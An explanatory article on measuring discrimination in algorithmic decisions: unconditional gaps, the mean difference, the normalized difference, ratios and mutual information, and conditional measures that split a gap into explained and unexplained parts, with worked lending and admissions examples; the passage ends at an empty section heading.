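# Measuring discrimination in algorithmic decisions: conditional and unconditional measures and their pitfalls

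## What does it mean to measure discrimination in an algorithm's decisions?

Lenders, employers, police forces and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, whom to search and whom to release before trial. Measuring discrimination in those decisions means comparing the decisions made about different groups of people. Usually at least one is a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. An unconditional measure compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, while a conditional measure compares only people who are alike in some further respect, such as income or later repayment. The two measures often give different results for the same set of decisions, and sometimes differ on which group is worse off.

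### From features to a decision

A lending model starts from features, written X, which are facts from an application and credit file, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. A learning algorithm uses past loans with known outcomes to estimate how often people with given features repaid. The model then turns each new applicant's features into a score. Ideally the score is the probability of repayment given the features, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification* that once someone has put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, the best decision rule is generally to approve applicants whose scores are above a threshold and refuse the rest.

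The threshold for approving a loan depends on what the lender stands to gain or lose. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that goes bad. An applicant who repays with probability p earns the lender 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. A lender with smaller losses would set a lower threshold and approve more people from the same set of scores. So any measure computed on decisions can change when the threshold changes, even if the model stays the same.

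Four letters are enough to describe most measures. A is group membership (A = 1 for the protected group, A = 0 for the comparison group). D is the decision, with D = 1 for the favourable one. Y is the outcome that the model predicts. Z is the conditioning variable, the thing an analyst holds fixed in a conditional measure. Take an invented lender with 200 applicants, and let Z be the length of their credit history:

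| Group (A) | Credit history (Z) | Applicants | Approved (D = 1) | Would repay (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Long | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Comparison | Short | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| **Comparison, total** | | **100** | **72** | **86** |
| Protected | Long | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Protected | Short | 60 | 21 | 42 |
| **Protected, total** | | **100** | **51** | **78** |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision, P(D = 1 | A): 72% for the comparison group and 51% for the protected group. Its base rate is the share for whom the outcome is true, P(Y = 1 | A): 86% and 78%. All the applicants with one value of Z, such as the 120 people with long histories, form a stratum. (A real lender could not fill in the last column, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

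### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the Council of the European Union's directive on racial equality, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A landlord who turns away minority tenants discriminates directly. A club that accepts only a driving licence as identification shuts out people whose eyesight is too poor to hold one, even though its rule never mentions disability and the club may not have intended to exclude them.

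The standard example in lending is redlining, which the 2023 Federal Reserve History essay *Redlining* defines as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. The American practice was openly based on race. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages from 1934, held that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood that was or could become Black, and its 1938 manual warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968, and the Federal Reserve classes it as disparate treatment, roughly the American counterpart of direct discrimination. Computer scientists use the term more loosely for any rule about places that falls hardest on one race, whatever its author intended.

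*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) shows how an analyst could expose such a rule when the lender's records contain no information on race. In its made-up example, 95% of the people in the records from one New York neighbourhood have a bad credit rating, and census data show that the neighbourhood's population is 80% Black. Suppose the records cover 100 people, 80 of them Black. Five do not have a bad rating. Even if all five are Black, the other 75 Black people do, which is 94% of the 80. The citywide rate is 25%, so the rate for Black people in this neighbourhood is at least 3.7 times as high. The calculation assumes that the people in the lender's records have the same racial mix as the neighbourhood, which census data cannot guarantee.

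Within the neighbourhood, the rule treats Black and White applicants the same. It therefore passes what Žliobaitė (2015) called the twin test in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*. The test requires that two people who are identical in everything except the protected characteristic get the same prediction. In the notation above, E(D | X, A) = E(D | X), so once the features are known, group membership does not change the expected decision. Žliobaitė treated this as necessary but not sufficient, and added a condition aimed at redlining, that differences between groups may be only as large as non-protected characteristics justify. The survey's formula leaves the justified level unspecified, and Žliobaitė conceded that finding and defending a value for it is very hard. Much of the disagreement over how to measure discrimination is about what that level should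 be.

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs ensures that it passes the twin test, because applicants with the same remaining features get the same score, but the model can still discriminate indirectly. The neighbourhood rule did so without using race, and a model with many inputs does not even need a strong proxy like a postcode. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many, which together can predict it.

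Deleting the group variable from a model's inputs may not remove the information it carried, because many weakly related features can together reveal group membership. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and that the features are independent and the groups equally large. The best guess of group membership from n features is then right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is 54% with one feature, 69% with 25, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but it still rises. If a model used the group variable, retraining it without that variable will tend to produce what Barocas and colleagues call an essentially equivalent classifier, one that reconstructs the missing input from the others.

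If the protected characteristic A is deleted from the records as well as from the model's inputs, nobody can compute selection rates by group. Žliobaitė also points out that a model built without access to group membership could be free of discrimination only by luck. The survey recommends letting the learning algorithm use A while building the model, but keeping A out of the inputs when the model makes decisions.

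### A gap, an unexplained gap and an effect

People use the word "discrimination" for at least three different quantities, and the invented lender's figures are enough to separate them.

The raw gap is the difference between the selection rates with nothing held fixed, which is 72% minus 51%, or 21 percentage points. The unexplained gap is what remains after accounting for differences in the conditioning variable. Among applicants with long histories, the lender approved 80% of the comparison group and 75% of the protected group. Among those with short histories, it approved 40% and 35%. The gap is 5 points in each stratum. The other 16 points arise because a smaller share of the protected group has long histories, and the lender approves applicants with long histories more often.

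The causal effect of group membership is, roughly, how much the lender's decision would change if the lender believed the same applicant belonged to the other group. The table does not contain enough information to calculate this effect. It could be the full 5 points if loan officers mark down protected applicants. It could also be zero if loan officers look at savings, which the table omits and which happen to be lower in the protected group. If protected applicants had larger savings instead, a lender could treat them worse than equally good applicants from the comparison group and still show no unexplained gap.

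Researchers sometimes measure the effect with experiments. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of fictitious résumés, identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers wrote the résumés, hidden differences in qualifications could not explain the gap, although people still argue about what employers infer from a name.

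The distinction matters a great deal in real lending data. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly 9 million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Most American mortgage applications go through underwriting software supplied by government-backed institutions. The software is not allowed to use race or proxies for it, such as postcode, but it was still less likely to recommend Black applicants for approval. If lenders had simply followed its recommendations, the denial rate would still have been about 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants.

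Lenders did not simply follow the software's recommendation, but their own decisions produced a raw gap of about the same size. They denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a difference of 9 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Holding the software's recommendation fixed reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Also controlling for credit score, debt relative to income, loan size relative to property value and many other factors reduced it to 2 points.

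Bhutta and colleagues think, with good reason, that the remaining 2-point gap overstates the effect of race on lenders' decisions. Among applicants who looked identical in the researchers' data, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend the Black applicants. Since the software could not use race, it must have been responding to risk factors missing from the researchers' data, such as cash reserves, which lenders could also see. Among the 100 largest lenders, those strictest with White applicants tended to have the largest unexplained gaps, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders were applying tough standards to unrecorded risk factors. The final version of the paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, keeps the conclusion that unobserved factors explain at least part of the remaining gap.

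These results don't establish whether the other 7 points are free of discrimination. The study counts only a lender treating applicants with the same risk differently because of race or ethnicity as discrimination. Black applicants' credit scores were on average over 40 points lower than White applicants', and Bhutta and colleagues say such differences may come from discrimination earlier in life, for instance in hiring. They also leave open whether lenders are justified in adding requirements to the software's, given that the government carries most of the risk. Three readers could use these records to put discrimination at 9 points, 2 points and less than 2 points without any of them making an arithmetic error.

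### How researchers came to sort the measures

Economists have studied discrimination since the late 1950s. Computer scientists took up the measurement problem in earnest in 2008, when Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, proposed searching decision records for discriminatory if-then rules. They warned that removing the discriminatory attributes was not enough. In a longer 2010 article, they gave the example of a dataset in which 25% of all New Yorkers but 75% of Black New Yorkers have a bad credit rating. Adding race to the rule triples the rate, and an analyst can flag every rule whose ratio reaches a chosen limit. Searching through rules is useful because discrimination may affect only a small subgroup. Ruggieri and colleagues noted that a bank's records might show no overall difference between men and women even though older women find it extremely hard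 to get a car loan.

Over the next few years researchers proposed many more measures, often introducing one in the same paper as a new algorithm to optimise it, which made results hard to compare. Žliobaitė's 2015 survey, followed by a journal version in 2017, grouped the measures into four classes, roughly in the order they came into use.

Statistical tests, which came first, indicate whether chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap. For the invented lender, the 21-point gap is 3.1 times its standard error. If the two groups really had equal approval rates, chance would produce a gap at least that large about twice in a thousand tries. These tests don't show whether a gap is large enough to matter, and they can miss a serious gap when there are few applicants. Absolute measures, also called unconditional measures, use only A and D to give the size of the gap, which is 21 points here.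 Conditional measures give the size of the part that legitimate differences don't explain, which is 5 points here.

Structural measures show how many people are affected. In one version, situation testing, the analyst finds the applicants in both groups who are most similar to each refused member of the protected group. If the approval rate among these similar applicants is higher in the comparison group by more than a set margin, the refused person counts as discriminated against. The measure is the share of people who meet this test. Computing it requires individual records, not just the totals in the lender's table.

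Žliobaitė presented the four classes of measures as complementary, since they capture different aspects of the problem, and they can give opposite results for the same decisions. Suppose that all the Black residents of a city live in one neighbourhood and all the White residents in another, and that a lender using only location refuses everyone in the first and approves everyone in the second. A structural measure called consistency, which checks whether each person gets the same decision as the people most similar to them, gives a perfect score, even though the raw gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points.

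Žliobaitė advised dividing the population into segments of similarly qualified people before comparing groups, because using an absolute measure alone means assuming that everyone is equally deserving of a favourable decision. The comparison within each segment still uses an absolute measure, so the resulting conditional measure shares that measure's quirks.

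## How is the raw gap between groups measured, and why do the measures disagree?

An analyst can compare two selection rates by subtracting one from the other, dividing one by the other, or using a more elaborate method. The common methods all show no gap in the same cases. For example, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that a ratio of exactly 1 is the same condition as a difference of exactly 0. But the methods measure the size of a gap differently, so they can give different answers about which of two lenders has the larger gap.

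### Six formulas

The selection rate is p₀ for the comparison group, p₁ for the protected group, and p for all applicants. The comparison and protected groups' shares of the applicants are w₀ and w₁.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Value when there is no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | p₀ − p₁ | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Normalized difference | (p₀ − p₁) / d_max, where d_max = min(p/w₀, (1 − p)/w₁) | −1 to 1 for equal groups | 0 |
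| Impact ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0 to 1, or 0 to ∞ if the order is fixed | 1 |
| Elift | p₁ / p | 0 to 1/w₁ | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 0 to ∞ | 1 |
| Mutual information (normalized) | I(D; A) / √(H(D) H(A)) | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The mean difference is the raw gap written as a proportion, so it is 0.21 for the invented lender with approval rates of 72% and 51%. Some studies instead report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the comparison group does better than a randomly chosen member of the protected group, counting ties as half. For yes-or-no decisions it equals 0.5 plus half the mean difference, so it adds no information.

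The normalized difference divides the gap by d_max, the largest gap possible given the share of applicants the lender approved. In the worst case, the lender approves everyone in the comparison group before anyone in the protected group. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, compares this to a hypothetical evacuation of the Titanic in which every first-class passenger boards a lifeboat before any third-class passenger. Let p be the share of applicants approved, and let w₀ and w₁ be the comparison and protected groups' shares of all applicants. If approvals run out before the whole comparison group is approved, the gap is p/w₀. Otherwise, all the refusals fall on the protected group and the gap is (1 − p)/w₁. The smaller of these two numbers is d_max. The invented lender approved 61.5% of applicants and its groups were equally large,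 so d_max is 0.385/0.5 = 0.77. Its actual gap was 0.21, which gives a normalized difference of 0.21/0.77 = 0.27. When the groups differ in size and the protected group is favoured, the result can fall well below −1 unless the analyst recalculates d_max for that direction.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which is 0.71 for the invented lender. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) also divides the lower rate by the higher one, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. Žliobaitė always divides the protected group's rate by the other group's, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) also fixes the pair of groups in advance, so a ratio above 1 shows that the usual direction has reversed. Analysts often flag impact ratios below 0.8, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity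 Tests for Measuring Fairness* notes that this "four-fifths rule" is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

Elift compares the protected group with everybody, including itself. The tripled rate of bad credit ratings among Black residents in the New York example is an elift of 3, for a bad outcome. Because the protected group is part of the total, elift can't exceed 1/w₁, which is 2 when the groups are equally large. (In Žliobaitė's survey, the formulas for elift and the odds ratio have the comparison group on top, but the limits given there, with 0 for maximum discrimination, fit the versions in the table above.)

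The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the refusal rate, so an approval rate of 75% gives odds of 3 to 1. Researchers often use the odds ratio because logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it directly, as e raised to the coefficient on group membership.

Mutual information, I(D; A), measures how much knowing a person's group A reduces uncertainty about the decision D. It is the sum of P(D, A) log₂[P(D, A)/(P(D)P(A))] over the four combinations of group and decision. Entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, measures how uncertain the decision or the group is to begin with, and dividing mutual information by it gives a value from 0 to 1. Mutual information is never negative, so it cannot show which group is worse off.

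### Three lenders with the same ten-point gap

Suppose three lenders each have equal numbers of applicants from the two groups. The strictest approves 15% of the comparison group and 5% of the protected group, the middle one approves 55% and 45%, and the most lenient approves 95% and 85%.

| Measure | Strict (15%, 5%) | Middling (55%, 45%) | Lenient (95%, 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
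| Normalized difference | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Elift | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Odds ratio | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.030 |

The mean difference is 10 points for all three lenders. The impact ratio makes the strict lender look far worse than the other two, because applicants from the comparison group are three times as likely to get a loan there as applicants from the other group. The normalized difference is the same for the strict and lenient lenders. The strict lender approves only 10% of applicants overall, so its gap would have been 20 points even if every loan had gone to the comparison group, and its actual gap is half that. The middling lender's gap could have been as large as 100 points, so its normalized difference is much lower.

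The impact ratio also depends on which decision the analyst counts. The strict lender refuses 85% of the comparison group and 95% of the protected group, which gives a ratio of 85/95, or 0.89, much closer to parity than the 0.33 for approvals. For the middling lender, the ratio for refusals is 45/55, or 0.82. The strict lender therefore looks much worse than the middling lender on approvals but slightly better on refusals. When the analyst switches from approvals to refusals, the mean difference and the normalized difference only change sign, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) shows similarly that, for medical outcomes, ratios for recovery and for death can lead to opposite conclusions about which group an exposure affects more, while the difference and the odds ratio cannot.

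Žliobaitė gives "slift" as another name for the impact ratio, but *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) defines slift using denials of a benefit, so values above 1 are the suspicious ones. By the second definition, the strict lender's slift is 95/85, or 1.12, close to parity.

These disagreements also arise with real systems. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared five face-recognition algorithms using published accuracy figures. On Asian faces, one algorithm correctly recognised 65.0% of women and 79.8% of men, and another 90.0% and 96.8%. The less accurate algorithm was the most biased of the five by the difference in error rates (14.8 points), and the more accurate one was the least biased (6.8 points). By the ratio of women's error rate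 to men's, however, the less accurate algorithm was the least biased (1.7), while the more accurate one came fourth out of five (3.1). By the ratio of success rates, the less accurate algorithm is again the more biased of the two (0.81 against 0.93).

Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed AI models photographs of faces and asked questions about the people in them. In the healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave an adverse answer, such as that the person looked sick, for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces, a gap of 0.8 percentage points and a ratio of 9. LLaMA-3.2 gave adverse answers for 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women, a gap of 11.8 percentage points but a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio is larger for InternVL3, but the gap in LLaMA-3.2 affects more people, with about 118 extra adverse answers per thousand men, compared with 8 per thousand Black faces for InternVL3. Khazaie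 and colleagues report both gaps and ratios.

### The effect of the overall selection rate

The mean difference is zero when a lender approves everybody or nobody, and it tends to shrink as the lender approaches either extreme. A lender can therefore reduce its raw gap just by moving the approval threshold.

Žliobaitė's workshop paper on accuracy and fairness, which introduced the normalized difference, shows this happening by accident. It uses the Adult dataset, a standard set of records for predicting whether someone has a high income. A prediction of high income counts as the favourable decision, and gender is the protected characteristic. In the test records, 24.7% of people had high incomes, and the gap between men and women was 19.9 points. A logistic regression that did not use gender predicted high incomes for 20.1% of people, with a gap of 17.6 points. By the mean difference, the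 model slightly reduced the disparity, but the normalized difference rose from 0.54 to 0.60. Naive Bayes, another standard method, predicted high incomes for only 14.4% of people when trained without gender. Its gap was 10.9 points, little more than half the gap in the data, but its normalized difference was 0.51, close to the 0.54 in the data.

The impact ratio agrees with the normalized difference here, and only the mean difference disagrees, so this example doesn't show that the normalized difference is better than ratios. About two thirds of the people in the dataset are men, so the published figures imply selection rates of roughly 31% for men and 11% for women in the data, and 26% and 8% for logistic regression. The impact ratio therefore falls from 0.36 in the data to 0.32 for logistic regression, which is a change for the worse, as it is by the normalized difference. For naive Bayes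 the ratio is 0.39, a slight improvement, which also matches the normalized difference.

### Žliobaitė's simulation

Žliobaitė's survey tested which measures can be trusted across different conditions by applying them to synthetic data with a known amount of discrimination. The method gives each of 10,000 people a random score between 0 and 1 and assigns them to groups at random, so that there is no discrimination at first. It then picks a random fraction d of the people and reassigns the group labels among them so that the comparison group gets all the highest scores and the protected group all the lowest. With d = 50%, everyone in the comparison group outscores everyone in the protected group within one half of the people, while the groups in the other half remain randomly mixed. Finally, the people with the highest scores get the favourable decision, up to an overall selection rate that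 Žliobaitė set.

Žliobaitė varied three parameters, namely d, the protected group's share of the population, and the overall selection rate, and averaged 100 runs for each combination. A good measure, by the survey's standard, would recover d regardless of the other two parameters.

The normalized difference tracked the level of discrimination, d. The mean difference moved in the right direction, but its size depended heavily on the selection rate and the balance of the groups. When the protected group's share and the selection rate were both 90%, the mean difference stayed close to zero even when d was nearly 100%. Mutual information had the same problem. It also understated intermediate levels of discrimination and could not distinguish discrimination against the protected group from discrimination in its favour.

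The impact ratio and the odds ratio were very sensitive to imbalance in either the groups or the decisions. Elift was steadier, but could greatly exaggerate discrimination at selection rates of 10% or 90%. Žliobaitė also objected that ratios are lopsided, because disadvantage to the protected group falls between 0 and 1 while advantage ranges from 1 to infinity. In the survey, Žliobaitė recommended the normalized difference in general, accepted the mean difference when groups and decisions are both well balanced, and advised against all ratios because they are too easy to misread.

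### Does the recommendation hold up?

The normalized difference was almost certain to pass this test, because the simulation defines discrimination as the quantity this measure estimates. That quantity is d, the fraction of people sorted into a queue with the comparison group in front. Among these people the gap is the largest possible, d_max, and among everyone else it is zero on average. The expected overall gap is therefore d × d_max, and dividing it by d_max gives d. The results show how the other measures behave if discrimination works this way, but they don't show that it does.

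Working out the selection rates makes it less clear that the other measures went wrong in these cases. When the protected group is 90% of the population, the selection rate is 90% and d is 100%, everyone in the comparison group is selected, as is 89% of the protected group. A mean difference of 11 points seems a reasonable description, even though the gap is as large as it could be. Žliobaitė also describes settings with almost no discrimination but high measured values for ratios. In one such setting, the protected group is still 90% of the population, but the selection rate and d are both 10%. The expected selection rates are then 19% for the comparison group and 9% for the protected group, an impact ratio of 0.47. The comparison group is selected about twice as often, and most people would not say the ratio exaggerates that gap.

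A different assumption about how discrimination happens favours a different measure. Suppose a loan officer discards one in three applications from the protected group that would otherwise have succeeded, and the groups are equally large and equally qualified. The protected group's approval rate is then 10% when the comparison group's is 15%, 40% when it is 60%, and 60% when it is 90%. The officer behaves the same way in all three cases, and the impact ratio is always 0.67, but the normalized difference is 0.2 in the first two cases and 0.6 in the third. Žliobaitė's queue with d = 20% would give the same approval rates as the officer in the first two cases. At the third case's overall approval rate of 75%, however, it would approve 80% of the comparison group and 70% of the protected group, so the normalized difference would stay at 0.2 and the impact ratio would rise to 0.88.

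Medical statisticians have had much the same argument. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) develops a proposal that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps made in 1958. Sheps held that one should compare how often an outcome happens if the treatment prevents it, and how often it fails to happen if the treatment causes it. A treatment may prevent a stable share of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, and then the ratio of cases stays the same between populations with different starting risks. Huitfeldt and colleagues say that this depends on strong assumptions, including that the treatment never has the opposite effect on anyone. By the same reasoning, the ratio of approvals suits a barrier that stops people who would otherwise have been approved, while the ratio of refusals suits favouritism towards people who would otherwise have been refused.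 An analyst with only the decision records usually doesn't know which happened, or whether both did.

Normalized differences and ratios also differ less than the survey suggests. When the overall selection rate is no higher than the comparison group's share of applicants, the normalized difference equals 1 − p₁/p, or one minus elift. At higher selection rates it equals 1 − (1 − p₀)/(1 − p), which is one minus a ratio of refusal rates. So the recommended measure is built from ratios, and it switches from comparing approval rates to comparing refusal rates as approvals become common. That is an advantage over the impact ratio for the lenient lender, who refuses protected applicants three times as often as others but has an impact ratio of 0.89.

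However, the normalized difference depends on the protected group's share of applicants. If the strict lender's approval rates stay at 15% and 5%, the normalized difference is 0.64 when the protected group is 10% of applicants and 0.17 when it is 90%. The mean difference, the impact ratio and the odds ratio do not change. The normalized difference would therefore improve if many more people from the protected group applied, even if the lender treated applicants exactly as before. This seems like a serious flaw in a measure of the lender's behavior.

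Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, make the most direct case for ratios. They point out that one minus the impact ratio equals the gap divided by the higher rate. Since a rate can't be more than 1, this number is never smaller than the gap, so a limit on the ratio also limits the difference, but the converse does not hold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a research convention that a difference below 0.1 is broadly acceptable. By that convention, a lender that approved 9% of the comparison group and nobody from the protected group would pass.

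Yeh and colleagues also drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models for each of several tasks and compared their error rates between groups. When the models had no access to group membership or close proxies for it, the differences in false positive and false negative rates were often small without any effort to reduce them, while the ratios still covered the whole range from 0 to 1. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference with little or no change. Yeh and colleagues asked five research teams why they had used differences, and all five said that earlier papers had. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless an application gives a specific reason for differences.

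They show that a given numerical limit is stricter for ratios, but this does not by itself make ratios better, because anyone who finds 0.1 too lax for the difference can choose 0.02. Their argument is strongest when both rates are close to zero, where a large ratio can produce only a small difference, but ratios are also least reliable there. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues show that as two error rates approach zero, the difference also approaches zero, but the ratio can approach any value, depending on which rate falls faster. InternVL3's ninefold ratio, for example, depends on about one adverse answer. The test set had 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, which gives 1,026 answers, so a rate of 0.1% is about one answer. One more adverse answer would have cut the ratio roughly in half but barely changed the difference.

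No single measure seems to suit every purpose. The mean difference is the natural choice for counting how many people a gap affects, and the impact ratio for measuring how much a barrier reduces someone's chances. The normalized difference is useful for comparing models that select different shares of the same applicants. If an auditor publishes each group's selection rate and size, readers can calculate all six measures, including the refusal ratios, which the impact ratio alone doesn't provide.

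## How do conditional measures separate explained from unexplained differences?

A university may admit fewer women because it treats them worse or because women tend to apply to programmes that reject most applicants. None of the six measures of the raw gap can distinguish these explanations. A conditional measure compares men and women who applied to the same programme, then usually combines the comparisons into one figure. The several ways of combining them can produce different results for the same records.

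Suppose a university has an easier programme, E, and a harder one, H. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses a similar example with medicine and computer science.

| | Men, E | Men, H | Women, E | Women, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted, equal treatment | 480 (60%) | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) | 160 (20%) |
| Admitted, unequal treatment | 480 (60%) | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) | 120 (15%) |

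Even when each programme admits men and women at the same rate, the university admits 52% of men and 28% of women, a raw gap of 24 points. Under unequal treatment, the women's rate falls to 22% and the raw gap grows to 30 points.

### Conditional parity

*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) defines decisions as satisfying conditional parity if people with the same value of the conditioning variable Z face the same distribution of decisions, whatever their group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means P(D = 1 | A = 1, Z = z) = P(D = 1 | A = 0, Z = z) for every value z. The university meets this condition in the equal version, with programme as Z.

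Choosing Z means choosing which differences to permit. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a consultant who says that her firm treats her worse than the men in her position. She compares herself only with them, and so accepts that the firm may treat people in other positions differently. Conditional parity requires the raw gap to be zero when nothing is held fixed, and it becomes error-rate parity when the outcome Y is held fixed.

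A zero raw gap does not guarantee conditional parity either. Suppose the university admitted 80% of women to E and 45% to H, and left the men's rates at 60% and 20%. It would then admit 52% of each sex overall, even though the men's admission rate would be at least 20 percentage points lower in both programmes. Ritov and colleagues think that differences rarely cancel out like this in practice.

When a model produces scores instead of decisions, two groups can have the same average score but different admission rates. Suppose every woman applying to E scores 0.5, while half the men score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The averages match, but a threshold of 0.6 would admit half the men and no women. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) therefore measures disparity as a distance between whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is roughly the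 average amount by which one group's scores would have to change for the two distributions to match, which is 0.3 here.

### Splitting the raw gap

The best-known way to split the raw gap appears in Žliobaitė's survey as the "unexplained difference". The survey takes it from a 2013 article by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, who had first set out the method in their 2011 paper. The formulas are:

explained gap = Σ p\*(z) × [P(Z = z | A = 0) − P(Z = z | A = 1)]

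unexplained gap = raw gap − explained gap

Here the reference rate p\*(z) is the share of applicants that programme z would have admitted if it had treated both sexes equally. Nobody can observe this rate, so the method uses the midpoint between the two groups' actual admission rates.

In the unequal version, the reference rates are 55% for E and 17.5% for H. The share of men applying to E is 60 points higher than the share of women, and for H it is 60 points lower. The explained gap is therefore 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.6 × 0.175 = 0.225, or 22.5 points, which leaves 7.5 of the 30 points unexplained. In the equal version, the reference rates are 60% and 20%, so the explained gap is the full 24 points.

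A conditioning variable can explain part of a gap only if it is related to both group membership and the decision. In the Adult income data, Žliobaitė and colleagues found that race explained none of the gap between men and women, because race and sex are nearly unrelated. Family relationship explained a lot of the gap, but its categories include "husband" and "wife", so it largely records sex. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not mean justified. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, leave the choice of acceptable explanatory factors to the law or to domain experts.

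### Reference rates and weights

Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge that there is more than one way to set the reference rates. They justify the midpoint with a model in which an admissions officer scores each applicant fairly, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and admits everyone above a threshold. The share of men who gain admission this way roughly equals the share of women who lose it, so the fair rate is about halfway between the actual rates for men and women.

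The invented university left the men's rates alone and cut the women's, so women lost 60 places and the raw gap widened by 6 points. The formula gives 7.5 points because it is based on the assumption that bias also raised the men's rates. The explained gap is 24 points and the unexplained gap is 6 if the men's rates are the reference, compared with 21 explained and 9 unexplained if the women's rates are.

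Choosing a reference rate is equivalent to choosing how much weight each programme's gap gets. The gap is 10 points in E and 5 points in H, and some algebra shows that the unexplained gap is an average of the two:

| Reference rates | Weights for E and H | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | Women's applications (20%, 80%) | 6 points |
| Midpoint | Average of men's and women's (50%, 50%) | 7.5 points |
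| Women's | Men's applications (80%, 20%) | 9 points |

The 6-point figure means that 60 more of the 1,000 women would have got in at the men's rates. The 9-point figure means that 90 fewer of the 1,000 men would have got in at the women's rates. If the question is how much women lost, women's applications seem the natural weights. Labour economists face the same choice when they split wage gaps with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

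The choice of weights is easy to overlook when the gap is the same in every stratum, because it does not change the result. In the 2011 paper's example, the gap is 10 points in both programmes, so all three sets of weights give 10. For the lender, the gap is 5 points among applicants with long credit histories and among those with short ones, so all three give 5.

The university might also have a fixed number of places, 580 in E and 160 in H. Equal treatment would then mean admitting 58% of both male and female applicants to E and 16% of both to H. With these pooled rates as the reference, the explained gap is 25.2 points and the unexplained gap is 4.8, which is smaller than the gap in either programme. The 4.8 points measure only how much the raw gap would shrink if the university filled its existing places at equal rates within each programme, which would move 24 places from men to women.

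Žliobaitė and colleagues considered pooled rates but rejected them for a good reason. Most applicants to H are women, so discrimination against women makes H look more selective, and the formula then counts part of the discrimination as a difference between programmes. But Žliobaitė and colleagues also say that a fixed number of places may describe university admissions better than a fixed threshold, which they think suits loans. The midpoint is therefore a somewhat awkward fit for their own admissions example.

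Their objection matters most when a model learns from past decisions. A model trained on the unequal records, with programme as its only input, would learn the pooled rates of 58% and 16%. It would satisfy conditional parity because it would treat men and women in each programme identically, but its raw gap would be 25.2 points. The original midpoint rates explain only 22.5 points of that gap, and the remaining 2.7 points would be discrimination carried over from the old decisions.

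Žliobaitė and colleagues demonstrated this effect with simulated records of 10,000 men and 10,000 women. In one scenario, both programmes had the same standards and the only bias was against women. A decision tree trained without data on sex still reproduced some of the bias by using programme as a stand-in, and it reproduced more when sex and programme were more closely related. They concluded that a fair model needs equal rates for men and women within each programme, and that those rates must match the reference rates from the original data. An auditor who calculated new reference rates from the model's own decisions would find no unexplained gap.

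### Propensity scores

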